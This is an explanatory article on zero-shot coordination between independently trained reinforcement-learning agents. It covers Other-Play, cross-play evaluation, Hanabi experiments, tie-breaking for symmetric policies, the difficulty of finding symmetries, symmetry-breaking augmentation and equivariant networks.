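# Zero-shot coordination between independently trained agents, the main methods and what limits each

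## What zero-shot coordination asks, and why training together does not prepare agents for it

Zero-shot coordination is a problem in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several agents learn by trial and error to act in a shared environment. Agents that learned separately must cooperate the first time they meet, without practice games or a chance to agree on anything. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the problem as the question of which learning rule several designers should choose when each will build an agent for games that none of them knows yet. A learning rule is a procedure that takes the description of a game and returns a way of playing it. The designers may agree on the rule but nothing else. Each then applies it alone, and the finished agents play together once.

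The standard example is traffic. Cars from different manufacturers meet on the road every day in situations that no engineer foresaw, and the manufacturers do not train their cars together. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) still uses this example, with Waymo, Tesla and Wayve as the firms. It also keeps the original conditions, under which the designers may not share what their agents have learned but may agree in advance on a learning rule that is not specific to any one game.

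### The model of the game

Researchers model such games as Dec-POMDPs (decentralised partially observable Markov decision processes). Suppose two robots approach each other in a corridor. The state of the game is the position and speed of both robots. Each robot's observation is only what its own camera picks up, not the full state. At each step, each robot chooses an action: swerve left, swerve right or slow down. The state and the two actions determine the probability of each possible next state. They also determine a reward, which is the same for both robots, such as 1 for passing at speed, slightly less for slowing down and 0 for a crash.

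A Dec-POMDP consists of a set of agents, states $s$, joint actions $a$, a transition function $P(s' \mid s, a)$, an observation function for each agent and a single reward function $R(s,a)$. An agent's policy $\pi^i$ is its rule for choosing actions based on all its past observations and actions. For two players, $J(\pi^1, \pi^2)$ is the average total reward the two policies earn together, usually with later rewards discounted slightly. A best response to a partner's policy $\pi^2$ is a policy $\pi^1$ that maximizes $J(\pi^1, \pi^2)$.

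### Self-play and its conventions

The usual way to train agents for a game like this is self-play. One training run controls both players and improves both policies until it has found, as nearly as it can, the pair with the highest score:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} J(\pi^1, \pi^2)$$

Self-play produced the superhuman programs for chess, go and poker. Those are two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) point out in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* that all optimal policies in such games are interchangeable. A player can use its half of one solution against an opponent using the other half of a different solution, and lose nothing.

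Cooperative games have no such guarantee. In the corridor, two robots pass safely if both swerve to their own right or both swerve to their own left. Each of these is a convention, one of several equally good ways to coordinate that works only if both partners use it. Which one a self-play run learns depends on its random starting point, so Treutlein and colleagues observe that robots from separate runs would crash half the time. Slowing down would be safe with any partner, but it earns slightly less reward, so a run that controls both robots does not favor it.

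The training score does not reveal that each robot depends on one particular partner, because each policy is a best response to the other's and the score is as high as it can go. Lupu and colleagues (2021), in *Trajectory Diversity for Zero-Shot Coordination*, add a second cause of failure. A new partner is likely to steer the game into situations that the agent never met in training. A robot whose partner always swerved right has had no practice with a partner that drifts left, so its behaviour there is an accidental by-product of training.

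### Ten levers

Hu and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a one-move game. Two strangers each pull one of the same ten levers without seeing the other's choice. They earn 1 point if they pull the same lever and nothing otherwise. Neither has a reason to prefer any lever, so they can do no better than pick at random, which gives them a $10 \times (1/10)^2 = 0.1$ chance of matching.

If one lever pays 0.9 instead of 1, strangers who still try for the full point choose at random among the other nine levers and earn $9 \times (1/9)^2$, or about 0.11, on average. Strangers who both notice that one lever is different and pull it earn 0.9 every time.

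Self-play never learns to choose the 0.9-point lever, although that is the best policy between strangers. A self-play run controls both players and can match them on any lever, so it settles on one of the nine worth a full point. When Hu and colleagues ran the experiment with 30 random seeds (the numbers that fix a run's random choices), the self-play agents scored the full point with their training partners but failed to coordinate with agents from other runs.

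What sets the nine levers apart from the tenth is symmetry. A symmetry of a Dec-POMDP is a relabelling $\phi$ of its states, actions and observations that leaves the game unchanged. For the transition function this means

$$P(\phi(s') \mid \phi(s), \phi(a)) = P(s' \mid s, a)$$

and the same must hold for the rewards and the observations. Hu and colleagues illustrate it with a robot in a square room whose goal lies in the centre. Flip the room top to bottom, exchange the actions "up" and "down", and the task is the same as before. In the lever game, any reshuffling of the nine full-point levers is a symmetry, while the 0.9 lever can only be swapped with itself. Policies that differ only by a symmetry earn exactly the same in self-play, so separate runs have nothing to hold them to the same one.

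### Measuring it: cross-play

The test for all this is cross-play. Researchers run the same training method several times with different random seeds, then split up the resulting pairs and let agents from different runs play together. For two runs $A$ and $B$ of a two-player game, with the superscript marking the seat at the table, the score is

$$XP(\pi_A, \pi_B) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\,J(\pi_A^1, \pi_B^2) + J(\pi_B^1, \pi_A^2)\,\right]$$

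Pairing agents from ten training runs in every combination gives a ten-by-ten grid of scores. The diagonal holds the self-play scores and the other cells hold the cross-play scores. The gap between their averages shows how much the agents rely on conventions private to their own run. Hu and colleagues describe cross-play as an easily measured proxy for coordination with unfamiliar partners. If agents from two runs of the same method cannot work together, they are unlikely to work with agents trained by another method, let alone with people.

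The converse does not follow, so some researchers also pair agents trained by different methods. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) measures both kinds of pairing in the same way and changes only the source of the unseen partner, which comes from the agent's own training method in cross-play and from other methods in inter-algorithm cross-play. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) defines the same two measures. Inter-algorithm cross-play is harder, and it goes beyond the task Hu and colleagues defined, in which the designers agree on a learning rule. A method that does well in cross-play but badly in inter-algorithm cross-play has still solved the problem they defined, though whether that is enough depends on which partners the agent will meet.

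Ordinary cross-play may also be too narrow a test, because nearly all published tests run a single program with different seeds. Two companies that agreed on a learning rule would each write their own program for it, and the programs would differ in many small ways. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested whether such differences matter. They built 22 versions of one zero-shot method by varying details such as the network's starting weights and the learning-rate schedule, and trained each version with eight seeds on Yōkai, a cooperative game. They excluded half the versions because those played too poorly even with their own partners. Among the other eleven, agents from the same version scored 4.89 together on average, and agents from different versions scored 4.85, a difference well within the margin of error. This result supports the usual test,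 but only for one method in one game.

### What the designers may share

Designers cannot cheat at the lever game by agreeing beforehand that everyone pulls the third lever. They choose the learning rule before they know the game, and Hu and colleagues assume that the designers have no common labels for its parts, so "the third lever" means nothing to a second designer.

Treutlein and colleagues turned this assumption into a formal problem. Each designer receives a copy of the game with its players, states, actions and observations randomly renamed. The designer trains a full team on that copy and keeps one member. The kept agents then play the original game together, with their policies translated back to the original names.

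Formalizing the task exposed a loophole. Suppose the agreed rule leaves several policies that are equally good but incompatible with one another. The designers can agree to break the tie with a neural network, generated from a fixed random seed, that assigns each possible course of play an arbitrary number independent of labels. They then keep the policy with the highest number. Treutlein and colleagues prove that a rule with such a tie-break can be optimal under the definition, even though the tie-break is an arbitrary convention fixed in advance, which the task was supposed to exclude. They therefore propose a stricter reading in which designers may share high-level ideas for a learning algorithm, but no random seeds, parameters or code. They concede that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague, and they don't formally define the stricter version.

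These versions all still assume that the game is common knowledge, meaning that every designer knows its exact rules, knows that the others know them, and so on. In practice, as Anwar, Pandian and colleagues (2024) note in *Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination*, this amounts to all designers having an identical copy of the simulator in which the agents train. The assumption is reasonable for a card game but implausible for rescue robots from several manufacturers at an earthquake site, because no one can specify the site in advance and each robot's sensors pick up something slightly different. Anwar and colleagues relax the assumption by giving each agent its own distorted copy of the game, but most work on zero-shot coordination keeps it.

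### Ad hoc teamwork and focal points

Ad hoc teamwork is an older problem related to zero-shot coordination. In *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (2010), Stone, Kaminka and colleagues asked researchers to build a single agent that can join teammates it has never met. They compare this to strangers in a park helping an injured cyclist without knowing who has a phone or can give first aid. To test a candidate agent, they propose drawing a competent team from a pool, replacing one member at random with the candidate, and recording the score. The candidate has to adapt to the teammates it is given. In *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (2022), Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues list the problem's assumptions: the learner has had no prior coordination with its teammates, it cannot control them, and all the agents share an objective, though some teammates may also have other aims.

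Mirsky and colleagues class zero-shot coordination as the special case in which every agent receives the same reward. That describes the rewards accurately but leaves out who the partners are, which matters in the lever game with the odd lever. Partners trained by self-play each pull one of the nine full-point levers, so an agent joining them earns about 0.11 on average by pulling any of the nine and nothing by pulling the odd lever, which pays 0.9. Treutlein and colleagues conclude that an agent trained for this population would spread its choices evenly over the nine. A zero-shot agent is designed for a partner whose designer faced the same problem and followed the same rule, so it pulls the 0.9 lever. Each choice suits the partner it was designed for, but a zero-shot agent paired with a self-play partner earns nothing.

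The two fields also differ in whether the agent can keep learning during play. Work on ad hoc teamwork typically lets the agent learn about its teammates as they play, while a zero-shot agent may not retrain its policy. A fixed policy can still react to the partner because it takes the whole history of the game as input, and Treutlein and colleagues note that good zero-shot policies often establish a convention during the game. For example, two agents that happened to pull the same lever in the first round could pull it again in the second.

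People solve some of these problems differently. The economist Thomas Schelling asked where two people should meet in New York if they had lost touch and could not call each other, and many chose Grand Central Terminal. Game theorists call such an answer a focal point. Its payoff is no higher than that of any other meeting place, and it stands out only because both people know the city. Focal points come from shared labels, which give the options meaning beyond the game's rules and payoffs. Hu and colleagues remove these labels. The 0.9 lever also stands out, but because of its payoff, which any designer can read from the description of the game.

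### Hanabi

The lever game is too simple to show whether a method works at scale, and most of the field's experiments use the card game Hanabi. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed it as a benchmark. Two to five players work as a team to build one stack of cards per colour, in order from 1 to 5. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two each of 2, 3 and 4, and one 5. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so each player sees everyone's hand except their own.

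On each turn a player does one of the following:

- **Give a hint.** The player names a colour or a rank and points out all the cards in one teammate's hand that match it. A hint costs one of the team's eight hint tokens.
- **Discard a card.** This wins back a token, and the player draws a replacement. It is possible only when the team has fewer than eight tokens.
- **Play a card.** If the card is the next one in its colour, it goes on the stack. If it is not, the card is lost and so is one of the team's three lives. Completing a stack wins back a token.

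The game ends when all five stacks are complete, the team loses its third life, or the deck has run out and everyone has taken a last turn. Each card on the stacks scores one point, for a maximum of 25.

A hint's grounded information is what it reveals by the rules alone, such as which cards are red and which are not. Teams never get enough of it to identify every card they need to play. Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, but it has 25 cards to play and needs both the colour and the rank of each. Good teams make up the shortfall by inferring why a teammate gave a hint. A player who learns that a single card is red when the team needs a red 1 will often play it without knowing its rank, reasoning that a teammate would not otherwise have used a hint token on it.

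A sensible stranger might make that inference, but self-play also produces conventions that no stranger could guess. Bard and colleagues trained agents in many separate runs and found one that used colour hints to tell its partner to discard the fourth card in its hand, and another that used different colours to indicate which card to play. Some of this variation comes from symmetry, since swapping any of Hanabi's five colours leaves the game unchanged. Symmetry doesn't explain all of it, because playing a card and discarding it have different results, and no relabelling turns one into the other. The two agents would therefore disagree about what a hint is for even if they agreed about the colours.

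Bard and colleagues paired the ten best of these agents for the two-player game with each other. Each scored 20 or more with itself, but they did far worse together, and some scored close to zero with every unfamiliar partner. A simpler type of agent in the same study, with no memory beyond the last action, scored somewhat lower in self-play, but its separate runs arrived at nearly the same strategy, mostly using rank hints to mark the newest card as playable. Bard and colleagues suspect that the short memory left few strategies to choose from. If so, self-play yields incompatible agents to the extent that they have room for elaborate conventions, and the highest scores also depend on those conventions.

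Hanabi scores from different papers are not always comparable, because papers score lost games differently. Under the published rules, which Bard and colleagues follow, a team that loses its third life scores zero, however many cards it has placed. Others let the team keep one point for each card placed. Hu and colleagues do this in their games with human players because they think it fits the zero-shot setting better. The choice makes little difference for agents that trained together, since they seldom misread each other, but agents that trained separately often lose, and Bard and colleagues found that the choice then has a considerable effect on scores.

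By 2020, agents trained through self-play scored close to the maximum in two-player Hanabi, but they had not become any better at playing with independently trained partners. Hu and colleagues tested one of the strongest learning methods of the time and found that agents averaged 23.97 points with their training partners and 2.52 with agents from separate training runs.

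## Other-Play, which trains an agent against relabelled partners

Hu and colleagues proposed a learning rule called Other-Play to close this gap. As in self-play, one training run controls both players, but before each game it shuffles the labels separately for each player, wherever the game's symmetries allow. A convention such as "a red hint means play your newest card" then fails during training, because red may have a different label for the partner.

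### The objective

Self-play searches for the pair of policies with the highest joint score, $\max_\pi J(\pi^1, \pi^2)$. Other-Play searches for

$$\pi_{OP} = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \frac{1}{|\Phi|} \sum_{\phi \in \Phi} J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))$$

Here $\Phi$ is the set of the game's symmetries, $|\Phi|$ is the number of them, and $\phi(\pi^2)$ is the partner's policy translated into the labels of one symmetry $\phi$. Every symmetry counts equally, as if the program drew one at random. The translation obeys

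$$\phi(\pi)(\phi(a) \mid \phi(\tau)) = \pi(a \mid \tau)$$

where $\tau$ is everything the player has seen and done so far. If the original policy plays a card after a red hint, and $\phi$ swaps red with blue, the translated policy plays it after a blue hint.

A policy's Other-Play score, $J_{OP}$, is therefore its average score across all partners that play the same way up to a symmetry. Other-Play agents choose the odd lever in the lever game because it scores 0.9 under every relabelling, while a full-point lever matches a relabelled partner's choice only one time in nine.

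### Why relabelling one player is enough

Two designers without common labels will each end up with their own random relabelling, but the objective relabels only the second player. Let $\pi^i_\Phi$ be the uniform mixture of relabelled policies, in which player $i$ draws a symmetry $\phi$ at random before the game and then plays $\phi(\pi^i)$ until it ends. Hu and colleagues prove that $J_{OP}(\pi)$ equals the score when both players use their mixtures, so relabelling only one player makes no difference.

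The proof needs two facts. Relabelling both players with the same symmetry never changes their score, because the game itself stays the same. And combining one fixed symmetry with every member of $\Phi$ gives back all of $\Phi$ in a different order, just as a quarter turn followed by each rotation of a square still produces every rotation once. With $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over randomly drawn symmetries, it follows that

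$$\begin{aligned}
J_{OP}(\pi) &= \mathbb{E}_{\phi_2}\, J(\pi^1, \phi_2(\pi^2)) \\
&= \mathbb{E}_{\phi_1, \phi_2}\, J(\phi_1(\pi^1), \phi_1(\phi_2(\pi^2))) \\
&= \mathbb{E}_{\phi_1, \phi_2}\, J(\phi_1(\pi^1), \phi_2(\pi^2)) \\
&= J(\pi^1_\Phi, \pi^2_\Phi)
\end{aligned}$$

The second line relabels both players with $\phi_1$, which doesn't change the score. In the third line, combining $\phi_1$ with a random $\phi_2$ gives another random symmetry, so we can replace the combination with $\phi_2$. The last line is the definition of the mixture.

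The training score therefore accurately predicts how well two independently trained agents will score together, but only if both have learned the same policy, apart from the labels.

### Relabelling during training

In practice, Other-Play is a form of data augmentation, a common technique that trains a network on altered copies of its data so that it learns to ignore the alterations. At the start of each training game, the program draws a separate symmetry for each agent. Each agent sees the game relabelled by its own symmetry, and the program translates the agent's actions back before carrying them out. The learning algorithm needs no other change, so Other-Play can be added to any self-play method.

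For Hanabi, Hu and colleagues permuted the five colours, which are interchangeable, giving $5! = 120$ permutations. If one player's permutation swaps red and blue, its network receives red cards as blue, and when it chooses to hint blue, the hint points out the partner's red cards. The partner's colours follow another permutation, so its network may receive the hint as green. A private code that ties a meaning to one colour therefore fails. The hint still conveys the information the rules give it, because the listener learns which of its cards match and can see which cards of that colour are already on the table.

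The relabelling adds little training time. Agents trained with or without it took less than about 20 hours to reach 23 points in self-play on the same hardware.

This version shuffles colours but not seats. Treutlein and colleagues extended the objective to games in which the players are also interchangeable, and found that the best policy may then have to choose at random. In their example, two players each pick one of two actions, and they earn 1 if they pick differently, lose 1/2 if both pick the first action and lose 1 if both pick the second. If neither knows which seat it will occupy, the best fixed plan earns 1/8 on average, while picking the first action with probability 4/7 earns 1/7. Ordinary Dec-POMDPs always have an optimal policy without randomness, so this wider objective is no longer self-play in a relabelled game. Treutlein and colleagues trained with a basic policy-gradient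 method, which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly, because they saw no clear way to use methods that estimate the value of each action.

### Results between agents

Hu and colleagues built their Hanabi agents on the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), at the time the best-scoring reinforcement-learning method for the game. They trained SAD with and without Other-Play, and with and without an auxiliary task in which the network learns to predict whether each of its own cards is playable, safe to discard or still unknown. For each of the four resulting methods, they trained 12 models, using three random seeds for each of four network designs. They then had each model play 10,000 games with every other model trained by the same method.

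| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play without the worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
| SAD with auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

In Hanabi, Other-Play raised the score between independently trained agents from 2.52 to 15.32, with almost no loss in self-play. Agents can therefore give up conventions that depend on particular colours and still find a strategy that scores about as well in self-play.

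The auxiliary task alone did slightly better than Other-Play alone, although it was meant to raise self-play scores. Hu and colleagues think it encourages agents to act on grounded information. The task is specific to Hanabi, and another game would need a different one. Adding Other-Play to the auxiliary task gained a further 4.4 points, but much of that gain came from one bad model, and the difference shrinks to 1.4 without the worst model of each method.

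The size of the network also affected cross-play. The four designs had one or two layers before the memory layers, with or without a shortcut around the memory. Under Other-Play without the auxiliary task, models of the simplest design cooperated almost perfectly with one another. With more complicated designs, separate runs arrived at different strategies and cross-play scores fell.

The likely reason is that shuffling colours rules out only conventions that depend on a particular colour. Without Other-Play, Hu and colleagues found an agent that hinted one specific colour to mean "discard your first card", while its partner from another run took the same hint to mean "play your second card". Other-Play eliminated such codes. But the least compatible agent trained with Other-Play used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". That code works under all 120 permutations of the colours,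 but an unfamiliar partner could not guess it. A larger network has more capacity to learn such codes. Bard and colleagues had seen something similar in self-play, where agents with a short memory settled on nearly the same strategy. Neither study isolated capacity as the cause.

### Results with people

Hu and colleagues also recruited 20 members of a board game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent, in random order and without being told anything about either. Some Hanabi decks are much harder than others, so two people played each deck, one with each agent.

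People averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. They lost all three lives in 45% of games with the Other-Play agent and 85% with the self-play agent. On the same deck, people scored higher with the Other-Play agent 15 times, lower three times and the same twice, which would be unlikely if the agents were equally good partners ($p = 0.004$).

The self-play agent was a strong baseline, a published model chosen for its cross-play performance. It averaged 20.99 with models that differed from it only in random seed, but scored only 9.15 with people. Cross-play between near-identical programs can therefore greatly overstate how well an agent works with other partners. The Other-Play agent also scored well below its cross-play level when paired with people.

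The test does not isolate the effect of relabelling, because the self-play agent came from an earlier project and other differences between the two agents may have contributed to the result. The scores also include cards placed before a game was lost. Under the published rules, a lost game scores zero, so given how many games each agent lost, the averages could not have exceeded 13.75 for the Other-Play agent and 3.75 for the self-play agent. The Other-Play agent did about as well as a hand-coded program from 2017 that was designed to play with people and had averaged around 15 points.

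### When several policies are equally good

Besides reporting good results in Hanabi, Hu and colleagues claim that Other-Play is the best possible meta-equilibrium, meaning an equilibrium between learning rules instead of between moves. If one designer uses Other-Play, the other cannot gain by choosing a different rule, and no other meta-equilibrium gives them a higher score. Hu and colleagues reason that without labels, a learning rule must return every relabelled version of a policy equally often. The designers will therefore play a uniform mixture of some policy's relabelled versions, and Other-Play finds the policy whose mixture scores highest.

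This argument assumes that only one such policy exists. Treutlein and colleagues found a counterexample small enough to work out by hand. In each of two rounds, two players each pull one of two levers. They earn 1 if their choices match and lose 1 if they do not, and after the first round each sees what the other pulled.

Nothing distinguishes the levers or the players, so both players choose at random in the first round. If their choices don't match, they can do no better than choose at random again. If they do match, the players can coordinate from then on by both repeating the lever they just pulled or by both switching to the other one. Each plan works under any relabelling, because the relabelling stays fixed for the whole game and "the lever we just pulled" refers to the same lever whatever its name.

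If both players follow the same plan, they earn 2 points after a first-round match and an average of −1 after a mismatch, or 1/2 overall, which is the highest possible Other-Play score. If one player repeats and the other switches, they earn 0 after a match and −1 after a mismatch, or −1/2 overall. When Treutlein and colleagues ran Other-Play on this game 320 times, about 51% of the runs learned to repeat and 49% learned to switch. Every run came close to the best possible Other-Play score, but agents from different runs averaged −0.03 when paired with each other.

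Such ties depend on the details of the game. With ten levers instead of two, players who switched after a match would have nine levers to choose from, so repeating is the only optimal plan.

Treutlein and colleagues suggest that ties may also explain why SAD with Other-Play still scored more than eight points lower in cross-play than in self-play in Hanabi. If so, better optimization would not close the gap. The "any colour means play your fifth card" code fits this explanation, since another run could just as well choose the fourth card. But nobody has shown that these strategies score exactly the same, and some runs may have stopped at inferior ones. In the Yōkai test by Wolski and colleagues, which also used Other-Play, cross-play scores clustered around several values, as they would if the runs fell into a few incompatible groups. Noticeably weak agents, which three of the eight seeds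 produced in one version, may account for some of this clustering.

### Breaking the ties

Treutlein and colleagues add a tie-breaking network to fix Other-Play. Every designer generates this network from the same random seed. Each designer then trains several policies with Other-Play, uses the network to score 2,048 games played by each policy, and keeps the policy with the highest average score.

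To keep labels from affecting the score, the program first replaces each label with a number in order of appearance, so "left, right, left" and "right, left, right" both become "0, 1, 0". It also averages over both ways of numbering the players. Designers with differently labelled copies of the game then give equivalent policies the same score. Agreeing on a seed for training would not achieve this, because a relabelled copy of the game produces different training data, so the same seed can lead to an incompatible policy.

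In the two-lever game, the average cross-play score rose from −0.03 with a single policy per designer to 0.14 with two, 0.48 with four and the maximum of 0.50 with eight. Using eight policies requires eight training runs instead of one, which is trivial for the lever game but not for Hanabi.

The repaired rule is optimal for designers without common labels, but the network still breaks ties arbitrarily. Treutlein and colleagues consider repeating the successful lever the reasonable plan, but only four of the 20 random networks they tried selected it. A shared preference for simple policies would be a less arbitrary tie-breaker.

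Even a sensible tie-breaker can choose only among the policies that Other-Play produces. In another game from Treutlein and colleagues, one player has an extra task in the final round, which makes the two players distinguishable. After a failed first round, policies that are optimal under Other-Play use this difference to have one designated player change levers while the other stays. The choice of player is arbitrary and differed between training runs. The average cross-play score was 0.90, and tie-breaking among 32 policies raised it to 1.97, close to the maximum of 2. Treutlein and colleagues would prefer both players to choose at random after a failure. By the game's payoffs, players who did this and repeated their lever after a success would earn 1.5 without having to agree on who moves. Other-Play never learns this policy because it scores below 2.

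Other games have nothing that agents can use to break a tie. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which two agents must pick the same card out of five. Other-Play prevents a habit such as "always pick green", but it does not determine which card to pick instead. The paper's method lets each agent see which part of the scene its partner's network is attending to, so that the two can converge on a card during the game. This raised cross-play scores above those of plain Other-Play in the card game and in two larger ones. Unlike Other-Play, the method requires partners that reveal their attention to each other.

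### The symmetries must be known

Other-Play can use only the symmetries its designer knows about. Hu and colleagues assume that these come with the game, and for Hanabi they supplied the colour permutations by hand. If the list of symmetries is incomplete, agents can still learn some arbitrary conventions. Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Expected Return Symmetries* that with an empty list, Other-Play is the same as self-play. Including relabellings that change the game also does harm, because it turns good partners into bad ones. Muglich and colleagues note that if everything is shuffled, the agent learns only how to respond to a partner that moves at random.

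*Modelling Opinion Dynamics at Scale with Deep MARL* (2026) applies Other-Play to a simulated population whose members guess between two options and may earn a reward for agreeing with their neighbours. With ordinary training, agents could collect that reward by all making the same first guess before receiving any signal from one another, which is not how opinions form. The right relabelling is obvious in this case because the two options are interchangeable, and swapping them at random removes the shortcut. The agents have different interests and each maximizes its own reward under the relabelling, so Other-Play is not restricted to fully cooperative games.

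When the symmetries can't be read off the rules, a program has to search for them, which is computationally hard. Treutlein and colleagues note that finding the symmetries of a Dec-POMDP is as hard as graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two networks are identical except for the names of their points. Narayanamurthy and Ravindran had reached a similar result in 2008 for problems with a single agent, according to *Expert-Guided Symmetry Detection in Markov Decision Processes* (2021). Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them*, prove a closely related result for games in which two players each make a single move, so the difficulty does not come from long games or hidden information. They also give fast algorithms for cases that restrict how a symmetry may relabel actions.

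These results measure difficulty relative to a complete table of the game, which nobody could write down for a game as large as Hanabi. Muglich and colleagues therefore describe discovering symmetries automatically in large Dec-POMDPs as potentially infeasible, and they learn a broader class of symmetries from trained agents instead. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, cite the same difficulty as a reason to look for methods that need no symmetries. A person can see from Hanabi's rules that the colours are interchangeable, but there is no such rulebook for cars meeting in traffic, one of the cases that motivated the problem.

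Other-Play also needs symmetries to be exact, which they seldom are in real payoffs. Tewolde and colleagues discuss a game in which two players earn 12 points for matching on yellow, blue or green and 10 for matching on red. Like the odd lever, red is the only option with no symmetric equivalent, so players without a shared convention should choose it. If the other three colours are instead worth 11.9, 12 and 12.1 points, no symmetry is left, so Other-Play reduces to self-play and chooses the colour worth 12.1. This works if both designers know the payoffs precisely, but if their estimates are slightly off, their agents may choose different colours and earn nothing. Tewolde and colleagues cite an argument by the game theorist van Damme that even the slightest uncertainty of this kind may justify both players choosing red.

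## Adding relabelled partners, symmetric networks and learned symmetries

Other-Play relabels a partner so that both agents learn to avoid arbitrary conventions. *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Hammond, Craggs and colleagues, 2024) uses the same relabelling to train an agent to join unfamiliar teammates and work out which convention they follow.

### Symmetry-breaking augmentation

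In their driving example, an agent trains only with cars that keep to the right. It learns to keep right too and crashes when it meets cars that keep left, even though those cars drive the same way except mirrored.

Symmetry-breaking augmentation adds a coin flip before each training game. On heads, the program mirrors what the agent sees and swaps its actions "steer left" and "steer right". A partner that keeps right then looks to the agent like one that keeps left. The agent meets both kinds of traffic equally often, so it does best by watching the oncoming car before choosing a side. Other-Play would more likely teach both cars to slow down, because neither car has a settled habit for the other to observe.

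The method starts from a partner pool $\Pi_{train}$, a set of already trained policies that stay fixed, and searches for the best response to all of them under all relabellings:

$$\pi_A^* = \arg\max_{\pi_A}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_j \sim \Pi_{train},\ \phi \sim \Phi}\ J(\phi(\pi_A), \pi_j)$$

The formula relabels the learner instead of the teammate. The score is the same either way, since $J(\phi(\pi_A), \pi_j) = J(\pi_A, \phi^{-1}(\pi_j))$, but relabelling the learner is more practical. If there were several partners, they would all need the same relabelling, or they could no longer coordinate with one another. If the partner is a physical machine, the program can't relabel its observations and actions because it has no access to them.

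Relabelling adds nothing if the partners have no conventions to flip. Hammond and colleagues therefore propose a measure, augmentation impact, that designers can compute before training:

$$\mathrm{AugImp}(\Pi, \Phi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_1, \pi_2 \sim \Pi,\ \phi \sim \Phi}\ \big|\,XP(\pi_1, \pi_2) - XP(\phi(\pi_1), \pi_2)\,\big|$$

Augmentation impact is the average change in a pair's cross-play score when one of the two is relabelled. Two cars that keep right score 1 together and 0 if one of them is mirrored. The mirror image comes up half the time, so their augmentation impact is 1/2. For two cars that always slow down, it is 0.

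The first experiment had two rounds and ten levers worth 1 point each. Each of the five training partners always pulled its own lever, and the ten test partners covered all ten levers. Without augmentation, the agent guessed among five levers in the first round and copied its partner in the second, which earns $1/5 + 1 = 1.2$ points on average with the training partners. In testing it scored 0.6, as it would if it earned nothing with the five unfamiliar partners. With augmentation, the agent saw partners use all ten levers in training. Its first guess was right one time in ten, but it could copy any partner in the second round, and it scored 1.1 in both training and testing.

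For Hanabi, Hammond and colleagues used existing agents as partners. Thirteen were trained with SAD and twelve with independent Q-learning (IQL), a basic method in which each agent learns the value of its own actions and treats its partner as part of the environment. The new agents trained with some members of one group and then played with the rest.

| Training partners | SAD, plain | SAD, augmented | IQL, plain | IQL, augmented |
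|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 8.15 | 9.12 | 11.52 | 11.84 |
| Six | 13.09 | 15.40 | 15.04 | 16.08 |
| All but two | 14.69 | 16.34 | 15.34 | 15.95 |

Augmentation raised the score in every case, though the gain with a single IQL partner could be due to chance ($p = 0.19$). Six SAD partners with augmentation did at least as well as eleven without it, so relabelling may reduce the number of partners needed. Augmentation impact was much lower for Other-Play agents than for SAD or IQL agents, which correctly predicted that augmentation would not significantly improve training with six Other-Play partners (19.39 with it, 19.27 without).

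The training carried over to some other kinds of partner. Agents trained with six SAD partners scored 17.72 with Other-Play agents, against 15.69 without augmentation. But with partners trained by Off-Belief Learning, which stops agents reading meaning into past moves, augmentation lowered the score from 4.51 to 3.85. Hammond and colleagues suspect the score fell because the augmented agents gave fewer colour hints. They gave fewer because a colour hint can set off almost any reaction in a partner with a private colour code. Off-Belief partners have no such code and rely on explicit colour information for about 65% of the cards they play.

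The method needs a list of symmetries and a pool of trained partners, and it can only produce relabelled versions of the conventions already in that pool. From a partner that treats a red hint as "play your fifth card", it can make one that treats a blue hint that way, but not one that treats a red hint as "discard". Because the partners are existing agents with fixed conventions, the results measure ad hoc teamwork, not how well two agents trained by this method would play together.

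### Building the symmetry into the network

Other-Play agents have to learn from many relabelled games that Hanabi's colours are interchangeable, and they may not learn it completely. Muglich, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2022), in *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination*, make it a fixed property of the network instead. They call a policy equivariant if relabelling what it sees relabels what it does in the same way:

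$$\pi(\phi(a) \mid \phi(\tau)) = \pi(a \mid \tau) \quad \text{for every } \phi \in G$$

$G$ is a group of symmetries, meaning undoing one or combining two always gives another member of $G$. If $G$ contains every reordering of the colours, any code the agent has for red must also apply to blue.

Averaging makes any policy equivariant:

$$S(\pi)(a \mid \tau) = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{\phi \in G} \pi(\phi(a) \mid \phi(\tau))$$

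For each relabelling in $G$, the program translates the history of the game into the new labels, runs the network on it and translates the output back. It then averages these outputs. If the colours in the history had different names, the average would contain the same terms in another order, so the agent would make the same choice under the new names. This requires $G$ to be a group, because an arbitrary set of relabellings would not give the same terms.

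The result depends on whether the averaging takes place during training or only afterwards. In the game with nine full-point levers and one worth 0.9, a self-play agent might always pull the third lever. Averaging this finished policy over all reorderings of the nine levers gives an agent that picks among them at random, and two such agents earn about 0.11. If the averaging takes place during training, the agent cannot prefer any one of the nine, so its best policy is to pull the other lever, which earns 0.9.

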